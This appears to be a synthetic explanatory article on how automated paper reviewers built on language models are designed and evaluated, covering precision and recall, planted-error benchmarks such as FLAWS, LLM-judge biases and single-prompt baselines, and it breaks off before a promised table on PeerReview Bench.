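# Architectures for automated paper reviewers

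## What an automated paper reviewer produces and what it is built from

An automated paper reviewer, or automated reviewer, is a system that uses a language model to produce a review, score, decision or ranking from a research paper. Some of these systems serve authors who want criticism before they submit. Others serve conferences and journals that have more submissions than qualified people to read them. The three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) received 17,051 submissions in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). The language model inside an automated reviewer is called its backbone model. Two automated reviewers with the same backbone model can behave differently because their prompts, stages and tools differ.

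### How peer review works

Authors submit a paper to a journal or conference. A journal editor or conference area chair (a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) has several experts read it independently. Each expert writes a review and usually gives a score. At most machine learning conferences, the authors then respond in a rebuttal, the reviewers may change their scores, and the area chair writes a meta-review that summarizes the reviewers' opinions and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Journals often let authors revise over several rounds, while conferences mostly run one round on a fixed schedule.

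Most of the evidence on automated reviewers comes from one yearly machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) reports that three to five people typically review each submission. On the review form, they write a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, give separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and state their confidence and an overall rating, which in 2026 could be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. ICLR's reviewer guide also lists four questions for them to answer: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. A careful reader can check much of the answer about claims against the paper itself, while judging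 significance depends much more on taste and knowledge of the field.

ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the submissions. Researchers favour this conference because it publishes nearly everything, including the reviews of rejected papers, on OpenReview, a website where conferences post submissions, reviews, scores and decisions. OpenReview, a nonprofit, handled over 278,000 submissions in 2025, according to *A letter from recent supporters* by Pineau, Precup and colleagues.

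These human verdicts are noisy, so a machine that reproduced one committee's decisions perfectly would also reproduce a fair amount of chance. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS, then called NIPS, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate sets of reviewers. The two committees disagreed on more than a quarter of those papers. Scores also change during the review process. Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly 20% of the papers in ICLR's top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards.

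### Four different outputs

People ask automated reviewers for criticisms, a score, a decision or a ranking, and each calls for its own yardstick.

A criticism is a self-contained point about one aspect of a paper, and is the smallest unit of a review that anyone can judge right or wrong. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are good. Recall is the share of known flaws that the reviewer finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are high. Where human experts cost too much to use as judges, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares reviews instead.

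A score is a number on the venue's scale, and a decision is accept or reject. A common statistic for decisions is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of decisions agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Raw agreement can mislead, since a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with 61% of ICLR's accept-or-reject decisions in 2026 but had a kappa of 0. A ranking puts papers in order of quality. Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, measures how closely two rankings of the same papers agree, from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

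For an ideal reviewer, all four would follow from one judgement, but in a real system one can be right while another is wrong. For example, a reviewer that adds two points to every paper's score keeps the ranking intact, but its scores are wrong, and a fixed cutoff on those scores lets in papers it should not. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, made up of 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals (talks, the more selective kind of acceptance). All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. But Gemini's median rating for the rejected papers was 6, the same as the human median for the accepted ones, so a cutoff at 6 would have passed at least half of the rejected papers.

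The same experiment shows that a reviewer can sort papers into two groups and still rank them poorly. None of the three models' ratings separated posters from orals, while the median human ratings were 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each gave a single rating on a coarse scale, whereas the human figure averages ratings from several people, and those ratings had helped decide which papers became orals. Still, a ranking has to distinguish among good papers, and a reviewer that uses only the middle of the scale leaves many of them tied.

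Sometimes automated reviewers give nearly the same scores to weak and strong papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, gave every group of manuscripts a mean score between 7.0 and 7.2 when they had only the text. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found a similar lack of variation in the scores of reviews written entirely by a model. How high the scores are overall also depends on the backbone model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points above the human reviewers, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points below.

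A system can also predict decisions without producing any criticism an author could learn from. Kang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as the length of a paper's title and whether words like "deep" and "neural" appear in its abstract. On ICLR 2017 papers, the best classifier predicted the decision correctly 65.3% of the time, against 57.6% for always predicting "reject". Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which Jayaram and colleagues describe, instead looks for objective errors and suggests improvements, and is deliberately designed not to rank papers. Ranking papers by the number of PAT's findings would work badly, because the count would partly reflect how ambitious a paper is. A forty-page paper full of proofs has more room for small slips than a thin paper with one experiment.

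Even systems that write full reviews differ in their strengths. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated reviewers with human reviewers on 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. CycleReviewer nearly matched the humans on how well it backed its points with evidence (0.483 against 0.493, where 1 is the maximum), but its recall of critical flaws was only 0.223 against their 0.311. DeepReview's recall of those flaws was 0.349. An LLM judge extracted and graded the evidence, and the list of true flaws came from the same human and machine reviews that were being compared, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

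### One planted flaw and the parts it passes through

A researcher can test an automated reviewer with a planted error, a flaw inserted on purpose to see whether the reviewer finds it. For example, a twenty-page paper on a new way of training image classifiers might claim on page 5 to beat the standard method by two percentage points "with the same training budget". The researcher could then alter a table in the appendix, on page 17, so that the new method makes 90 passes over the training data and the standard method makes 30. This invalidates the main claim, but a reviewer who reads only the main text will miss it.

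The first part of the reviewer converts the paper's file into something a model can use. This is necessary because a PDF mostly records where characters sit on a page, and often doesn't record which column of a table they belong to. The system in *PaperDoctor* (2026) converts a paper and its code into text with section headings, an image of every page, an index of the code and a parsed bibliography. If the converter scrambles the appendix table and the 90 and the 30 lose their headings, a model that works from the text alone can't find the flaw. Jayaram and colleagues report that PDF parsing was among the most frequent complaints from authors who tried PAT.

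The reviewer then reads the paper, using either a single prompt or several agents. A single-prompt reviewer is one model that receives the paper and one set of instructions and writes the review in one pass. It has pages 5 and 17 in view together, which it needs to catch the contradiction between them. But it also has to check everything else in that pass, and Jayaram and colleagues argue that verifying difficult mathematics can use up all the text a model can handle in one call. An agent is a model instance with its own instructions and sometimes tools such as search or code execution. In a multi-agent reviewer, several agents divide the paper, the criteria or the roles and pass results to one another. Each page can get more attention this way, but if one agent receives the experiments and another the appendix, neither has both halves of the contradiction. PAT addresses this by giving each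 agent a segment to check and the whole paper as context.

Retrieval means fetching material from outside the paper, usually earlier publications, and adding it to what the model reads. For the invented paper, it might find the original article on the standard method, which used 90 passes and reported a higher accuracy for that method than the new paper does. Retrieval is more often used to judge novelty, because rereading a manuscript can't show that somebody else did the work first.

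Next the model writes its criticisms. A useful criticism names the table and the two numbers. A bland one, such as a request to compare against more baselines, may well be correct but misses the problem. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models raised missing baselines more often than human reviewers did. Prompts shape this step, and so can fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on past papers and their reviews. OpenReviewer, a system covered in the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is a small Llama model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Such training can plausibly teach a model the format and severity of real reviews, but it is less clear whether it teaches the model to compare page 5 with page 17.

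Language models also produce false criticisms, so many designs add a checking step. In self-reflection, the model criticises and revises its own review. Other designs give the draft to a separate agent, or run a web search to confirm that a cited paper exists. PaperDoctor labels high-confidence findings as errors and findings that a human should check as warnings. Checking can also make a review worse. For example, a second pass might delete the true criticism because page 5 plainly states that the budgets were equal.

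An ensemble is several reviews of the same paper, aggregated by averaging, voting or a summarising meta-review. Jayaram and colleagues give an example in which each review lists ten possible problems and has a one in ten chance of catching the critical one. Ten reviews yield about 100 items, and on average one of them is the critical problem. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one catches it rises from 10% to about 65%, but somebody has to read all 100 items. A majority vote would shorten the list but would almost certainly remove the critical problem.

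The last part is scoring. Some systems derive a number or a decision from the criticisms, some prompt the model for it directly, and others have the model pick the better of two papers. Even if the planted flaw gets through every earlier step and into the review, it may not affect the score. The review can list it between a typo and a request for more datasets, and the paper can still get an 8.

Most reviewers have more than one of these parts, but few have all of them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into prompting, retrieval, agents, training and hybrids, and notes that many practical systems combine several.

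### From acceptance prediction to whole conferences

The field began with public data. PeerRead, which Kang and colleagues released in 2018, contains 14,700 paper drafts with their accept or reject decisions, and 10,700 expert reviews. Besides the acceptance classifiers, they trained models to predict scores for aspects such as originality. Wu and colleagues describe research before 2023 as mostly limited to sub-tasks like these, because models could not yet write good complete reviews. GPT-4 brought complete reviews within reach. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. Many fine-tuned and multi-agent reviewers followed in 2024 and 2025, along with systems trained with reinforcement learning,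 which rewards a model for reviews that do well on some measure of quality.

Official conference-wide use came in late 2025, when AAAI, a large general AI conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). AAAI has kept a "non-decisional" AI review in the first phase of its 2027 edition. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work with or without a language model. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gave feedback to authors instead, covering more than 4,700 submissions to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. NeurIPS used it later, and Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues have since announced it for ICLR in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*.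 In the AAAI and PAT programmes, the organisers used AI to criticise papers and left the scores, decisions and ranking to people.

Each added part requires more model calls and money, and often more reading time for whoever receives the result. Anyone building or buying an automated reviewer needs to know which parts make its reviews more reliable, and how much expense and time each one adds. Because most systems change several parts at once, a good overall result does not show which parts were responsible. An ablation tests this directly by removing or changing one component to see how much the result depends on it.

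## Choosing how to measure whether reviews are reliable

An ablation compares two versions of a reviewer, so its result is only as reliable as the measure used to compare them. Researchers mostly use five measures: correlation with human scores, agreement with accept-or-reject decisions, recall of planted errors, expert ratings of individual criticisms, and preferences between whole reviews.

### Repeatability and validity

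A reviewer is repeatable if it gives the same answer when it reads the same paper twice, and valid if the answer is right. Repeatability is much easier to test, since it only requires running the system again, but it is weak evidence of validity. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree with each other and still choose badly. Similarly, a reviewer that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly repeatable but would not separate good papers from bad ones.

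Some repeatability is still necessary, because a reviewer that gives the same paper a 3 on one run and an 8 on the next is wrong at least once. Changing the prompt is a harder test than rerunning the reviewer. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language processing, with five prompts. They ran the four open models three times, and the overall results barely changed between runs. The prompt mattered more. Qwen3.6-35B's correlation with human scores averaged 0.28 over the five prompts but was 0.39 with the best one, so a study that reports only its best prompt probably overstates the correlation other users would get.

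### Correlation with human scores

Measuring the correlation between automated and human scores treats the human scores as the truth. This measure is popular because OpenReview provides human scores for free. Studies usually report Pearson's r. Like Spearman's rho, it ranges from -1 to 1, but it compares the scores themselves instead of their order.

The difficulty is that human reviewers disagree. In the data of Hatzel and colleagues, the scores of people reviewing the same paper correlated at only 0.264, and ICLR's scores are similarly noisy. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, estimated where such disagreement comes from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as a sum of three parts:

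score(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's general leniency, and e is the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. Once leniency is removed, about half of the remaining variation is personal opinion.

This limits the correlation a machine can reach. Under the model, the scores of a machine that predicted f exactly would correlate at only √(1.28 / 2.55), or about 0.71, with one reviewer's corrected score. Where reviewers correlate with each other at 0.264, the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 0.51. A correlation of 0.4 might therefore be a good result at one venue and a mediocre one at another.

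The way a study computes the correlation also matters. Hatzel and colleagues compared each model's score with the closest of the paper's human scores, which makes the model look more accurate. GPT-5.4 with its best prompt reached a correlation of 0.381 on all papers, but 0.317 on accepted papers alone and 0.274 on rejected ones, so part of the overall correlation probably came from telling the two groups apart. Its average error against the mean human score was 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while giving every paper 2.5 would have produced an average error of 0.68. Correlation doesn't measure the size of these errors, so the average error is worth reporting as well.

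Human scores may also be a poor guide to a paper's value. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation (coefficient 0.05) between scores and later citations for 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, although they did find one for rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of value, but the result suggests that reviewers recognise weak papers better than they rank good ones.

### Agreement with decisions

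Decisions can vary widely between committees, even though each draws on several reviews and a discussion and so might be expected to be steadier than a score. In the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a figure of 50.6% when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, using 882 duplicated papers whose reviewers did not know about the experiment.

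The 2021 committees agreed on 77.0% of the papers, mostly because both rejected so many. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have agreed on 64.9%, so the real committees' Cohen's kappa was about 0.34. An automated reviewer with the same kappa would predict a committee's decisions about as well as a second committee does. A much higher kappa is possible, but it would be a reason to check whether the model had seen the decisions in training.

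Decisions about which papers are best are even noisier. The two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or spotlights, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Those selections alone are too inconsistent to judge whether a machine can rank excellent papers.

One way to reduce the noise is to compare papers from opposite ends of the quality range. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) paired strong papers with weak ones, using citations, decisions and review scores as rough signs of quality, and checked which paper drew more comments. OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer, wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs when its backbone model was GPT-5.5. A single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 80%, with fewer than four comments per paper. But these pairs are easy to tell apart, and the papers date from 2021 and 2022, so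 the models may have seen them in training.

An author can't tell from scores or decisions whether the criticisms are any good. Two reviewers can both recommend rejection, one because the paper has a real flaw and the other because they misread it.

### Recall of planted errors

A researcher who plants an error in a paper knows what the reviewer should find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind, built from 623 papers that ICML accepted in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 inserted the errors. Each model listed a paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to undermine it. A fresh copy of the same model threw out edits that contained an open admission of the error, only restated a known limitation, or looked too easy to spot.

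For the last filter, Xi and colleagues gave the same model the altered paper, told it that the paper contained a broken claim, and asked it to find the error. They kept only the errors it missed. After they also dropped papers that would not compile, 5% of GPT 5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 remained. They then kept one error per paper in each model's set, which gave 713 test cases.

Five models then read the PDFs and looked for errors, without writing a full review. Each could return up to ten excerpts, with the most serious first. An excerpt counted as a hit if its wording was close enough to a passage affected by the error, or if an LLM judge called it a match. Xi and colleagues considered the wording close enough if the number of word changes needed to turn one text into the other was less than half the number of words in the longer text. On 253 cases where two human annotators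 agreed, the automatic verdict matched theirs 246 times.

| Model (2025) | Found with 1 excerpt | Found within 3 | Found within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The models score similarly when each gets one guess. Much of the gap in the last column probably comes from list length, since GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini four. The filter also made the test unfair to the two models that inserted errors. GPT 5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini inserted but 30.9% of its own, which it had already missed once. Xi and colleagues therefore left out each model's results on the errors it had inserted when ranking the five, and GPT 5 still came first.

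Newer models have scored higher on other sets of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. Nguyen and colleagues measured a score of 71.6% for OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 across eight fields. These figures can't be compared with the 39.1%, because how hard the errors are to catch depends heavily on how the researchers made them.

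Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Litvak had to discard his first set because the models found the errors too easily. An edit may also contradict a sentence elsewhere that the editor forgot to change, whereas an author who misunderstands a method tends to carry the mistake through the whole paper. Planted errors can also be unlike the mistakes people make. FLAWS, for example, kept errors because a particular model failed to detect them. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

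No one knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so 70% recall on planted errors could mean higher or lower recall on natural ones. The same uncertainty applies to SPECS, the planted-error benchmark that Biswas and colleagues built to test AAAI's reviewer. Planted errors are most useful for comparing two designs on the same papers, because both are tested on the same artificial errors.

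### Counting false alarms as well

If recall is the only measure, a reviewer can score better simply by making more comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 errors but made 704 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

Suppose a paper has ten known flaws. Reviewer A makes 20 criticisms, of which 8 are good, and those 8 cover 6 of the flaws. (The numbers differ because two criticisms can address the same flaw, or a good criticism can concern something that isn't on the list.) Reviewer B makes 5 criticisms, of which 4 are good, and they cover 4 flaws.

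| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 0.60 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48 | 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53 |
| Bad criticisms to read | 12 | 1 |

B has the higher F1, but an author with a week before the deadline might prefer A, since sorting out twelve bad criticisms is better than publishing two more flaws. An area chair with fifteen papers to handle would probably choose B. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but few users value them equally.

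Measuring precision requires judging every criticism, including those about flaws that nobody planted. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran each reviewer on the unaltered copies as well. They used code and panels of models to judge the problems flagged in the unaltered copies. On the unaltered machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with a one-sentence prompt, of which 12 were false, and 69 with a 978-line prompt, of which 9 were false. The share of false flags rose from 9% to 13%, although their number fell, because the long prompt also reduced the number of sound general comments. Recall of the planted errors was 63.9% with the short prompt and 81.1% with the long one.

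These shares are probably too low, because Zubeldia and colleagues counted only definite claims of a problem and did not treat ambiguous ones as false. The shares also vary widely by kind of criticism. Across the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematical flags on machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of the general ones.

### Expert ratings of single criticisms

To compute precision, we first have to define a good criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess each criticism in reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether the criticism was correct, if so whether it was significant, and, if it was at least marginally significant, whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. A criticism had to pass all three tests to count as fully positive. This method comes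 closest to measuring what an author wants to know, and it can give credit for a real flaw that no one had listed.

Expert rating is also slow. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. Pairs of experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on evidence 88.0%, but on significance only 59.9%, so small differences in significance between two reviewers deserve little trust. Ratings measure precision well, but they can't reveal a flaw that every reviewer missed, so measuring recall requires a separate list of flaws.

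### Preferences between whole reviews

Asking people which review they prefer, or how good each one is, captures qualities that an error count misses, such as tone and priorities, but a review's length and recommendation can also bias their answers. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews with repetition and filler, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. Evaluators rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Authors also rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher than reviews that recommended rejection, even when the two were similar in length and other people had rated them about equally good.

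These biases are relevant to AAAI's 2025 survey on its AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including thoroughness and the detection of technical errors. But the AI reviews had no score or recommendation that could annoy an author, and some respondents found them too long. The advantage was larger among authors than among committee members, as one would expect from Goldberg and colleagues' result. Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. The survey is decent evidence that people found the AI reviews useful, but much weaker evidence that these reviews were more accurate than human ones.

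### How LLM judges err

LLM judges have biases of their own. For example, a judge that compares two reviews may favour one because it comes first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this effect as high as 10 to 15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

LLM judges also tend to prefer longer texts, as people do. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read both images and text were even more prone to this bias than to order effects. Researchers can tell the judge to ignore length, or make all the reviews the same length. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's model may fail on another's.

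The third bias is self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or by people. Some of it is legitimate, since a strong model may have written the better text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists mainly on tasks the judge does badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduces it. By that logic, a judge that can't find a flaw is unlikely to mark down a review by the same model for missing it.

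The standard precaution is to use a judge from a different model family, or a panel of judges from several families. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from three companies to decide whether a reviewer had found each planted error, and all three agreed 93.5% of the time. This agreement is evidence that the verdicts are repeatable, but there is little evidence that they are correct, because a human checked them on only one paper.

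Controls aren't always enough. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, held all their AI reports to a common length and template, but a judge from an unrelated model family still reversed the authors' preference. The risk seems greatest when a judge compares human and machine writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Judges agreed better with experts in *IdeaScientist* (2026), where they scored only machine-written research proposals. The top three judges' scores correlated with the average of two experts' scores at 0.51 to 0.59, and the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56.

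LLM judges are more dependable when the question is narrow. GPT-5.4 was 92.7% accurate at deciding whether two criticisms made the same point, tested on 164 pairs that Kim and colleagues had labelled by hand. When Phan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 15 senior researchers, agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on which aspect of a paper a point addressed, but only 0.33 on how severe a flaw was. A study that uses a judge to match criticisms against a fixed list of flaws is therefore more reliable than one that asks it which of two reviews is better.

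## Starting with one strong model and one prompt

The single-prompt reviewer is the simplest design, and a design with more stages has to beat it to justify the extra cost. A builder who compares a new design with a weak version of this baseline will credit the design with gains that a better prompt or a newer model would also have produced.

### What goes into the prompt

A good baseline prompt contains the whole paper with its appendices, the venue's reviewer guidelines and a required format. Some builders add an example review to show the model the right tone and level of detail, although the model may also copy the example's complaints. In outline, the prompt might read:

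> You are reviewing a paper for [venue]. Judge it by these guidelines: [the venue's text]. List at most five problems, the most serious first. For each one, quote the relevant passage or numbers, give the page, and explain how the problem affects the paper's claims. If you find no serious problem, say so. Then rate the paper on this scale: [each score, with its meaning]. Example of a good review: [text]. Paper: [full text, tables, figures and appendices].

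The limit of five makes the model choose which problems to report, and the quotations let an author check each one quickly. The model may also report nothing, which removes one reason to invent problems.

A narrow prompt gives the model a much smaller task. In the invented paper, the new method trained for 90 passes over the data and the standard method for 30. A narrow prompt for catching this might read: "Find every comparison between two methods. For each, state how many passes over the training data each method made, and quote the source." This prompt would probably expose the mismatch, but it would miss a flawed proof. If a reviewer is built from narrow prompts, they must cover every kind of problem it is meant to catch.

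### ReviewerGPT and what has changed since

In a pilot study for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) found that GPT-4 gave more useful answers to specific questions than to a request to write a review. Their three main experiments used only targeted prompts, so those experiments don't measure how much the targeting helped.

For their first experiment, Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one planted error. One prompt told GPT-4 to check every claim, a second added a worked example, and a third supplied the paper a few sentences at a time. Liu and Shah collected three responses to each prompt and counted an error as found if any response caught it. GPT-4 found 5 errors with the first prompt, 6 with the second and 7 with the third. It missed one error in all six responses to the prompts that supplied the whole paper, but caught it in all three responses to the piecemeal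 prompt. Thirteen papers are too few to rank the prompts with confidence. In all six papers where GPT-4 failed, the text lacked a complete proof, so finding the error required outside knowledge. Eight other models of the time found no errors.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 checked 119 answers that authors had given on the NeurIPS checklist, which asks, for example, whether the paper states its limitations. GPT-4 was right 86.6% of the time. The authors had answered "yes" to all of these questions and were right equally often, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done as well as GPT-4. But GPT-4 disagreed with 75% of the authors' wrong answers, which are the ones a conference wants to catch.

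In the third experiment, GPT-4 had to pick the better of two abstracts, one of which Liu and Shah had deliberately made worse. It chose wrongly in 6 of 10 pairs, once because the worse abstract used bombastic language. Even a short question can be hard if it requires an overall judgement, as this one did.

Models have since become far better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracked error detection in policy evaluation research. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the benchmark's single-error test. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. The paper's precision figures are for an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 99%.

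Medical papers show a similar change. Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California gave 15 general-purpose models three clinical trial papers with planted errors, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and even the weakest model found more than half. In a 2008 study, 607 human reviewers found 27%. Shah, who co-wrote *ReviewerGPT?*, called the comparison a little unfair because nobody had told those reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped at the first fatal one.

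Detailed instructions still help. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had higher recall with the longer prompt. In 2023, builders had to ask a model narrow questions to get much use out of it, but now such questions mostly help it find what a general prompt misses.

### One agent with files, code and search

A stronger baseline keeps one model and one prompt but lets the model open files, run code and search the web before it writes its review. Kim and colleagues built such an agent for their study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, in the versions posted before peer review. The agents had the text, figures and supplementary files, and source code for 74% of the papers. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so the agents couldn't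 look up the published papers or their reviews.

The prompt set out *Nature*'s six review criteria and allowed at most five criticisms, each backed by exact quotations. It also gave the agent a to-do list: read everything, try to run the code, search the literature, then recheck every criticism before writing it down.

The 45 scientists in the study judged the human and AI reviews by the same rules. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The table gives averages per paper. "Fully positive" criticisms are correct, well evidenced and at the top level of significance.

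| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct points (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more incorrect points than the top-rated human, but the scientists more often judged the models' correct points significant. All three lead that human on the combined measure, but only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.009).

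The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter standard for them. A reviewer that submits only its five best points should have a higher share of good ones than a person who also lists typos. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 to those from GPT-5.2, though both totals count some criticisms twice because two scientists rated 27 of the papers. The scientists also knew which reviews came from a model. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.2's main points were worth an author's time, but it doesn't show that its reviews contained as much useful criticism as the best human ones.

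About 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. A single model raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's points, compared with 26% for another human. The models made the same points as one another much more often than the humans did.

### Recurring weaknesses and strengths

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' written complaints into 16 kinds of weakness. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms, with 54 of 260 comments. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments objected to demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

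In 37 comments, scientists complained that a model reported something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper failed to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to summarisation. When the agent's working history grows too long, the model summarises the earlier part and can lose details it needs later.

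The scientists praised the models most often for checking statistics and methods (45 comments), and also for reading the source code (28 comments). One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the expert rarely had time to do. A model that receives only the PDF can't make that comparison. But Kim and colleagues didn't run the same models without tools, so their study doesn't show how much the tools improved the reviews overall.

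### PeerReview Bench and the rival services

Few builders can get 469 hours of expert time, so Kim and colleagues turned 78 of the papers into a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which an LLM judge replaces the scientists. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge rates fully positive. Recall is the share of the humans' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. The benchmark covers twelve backbone models and two rival services, Stanford Agentic Reviewer and OpenAIReview. The table shows a selection.

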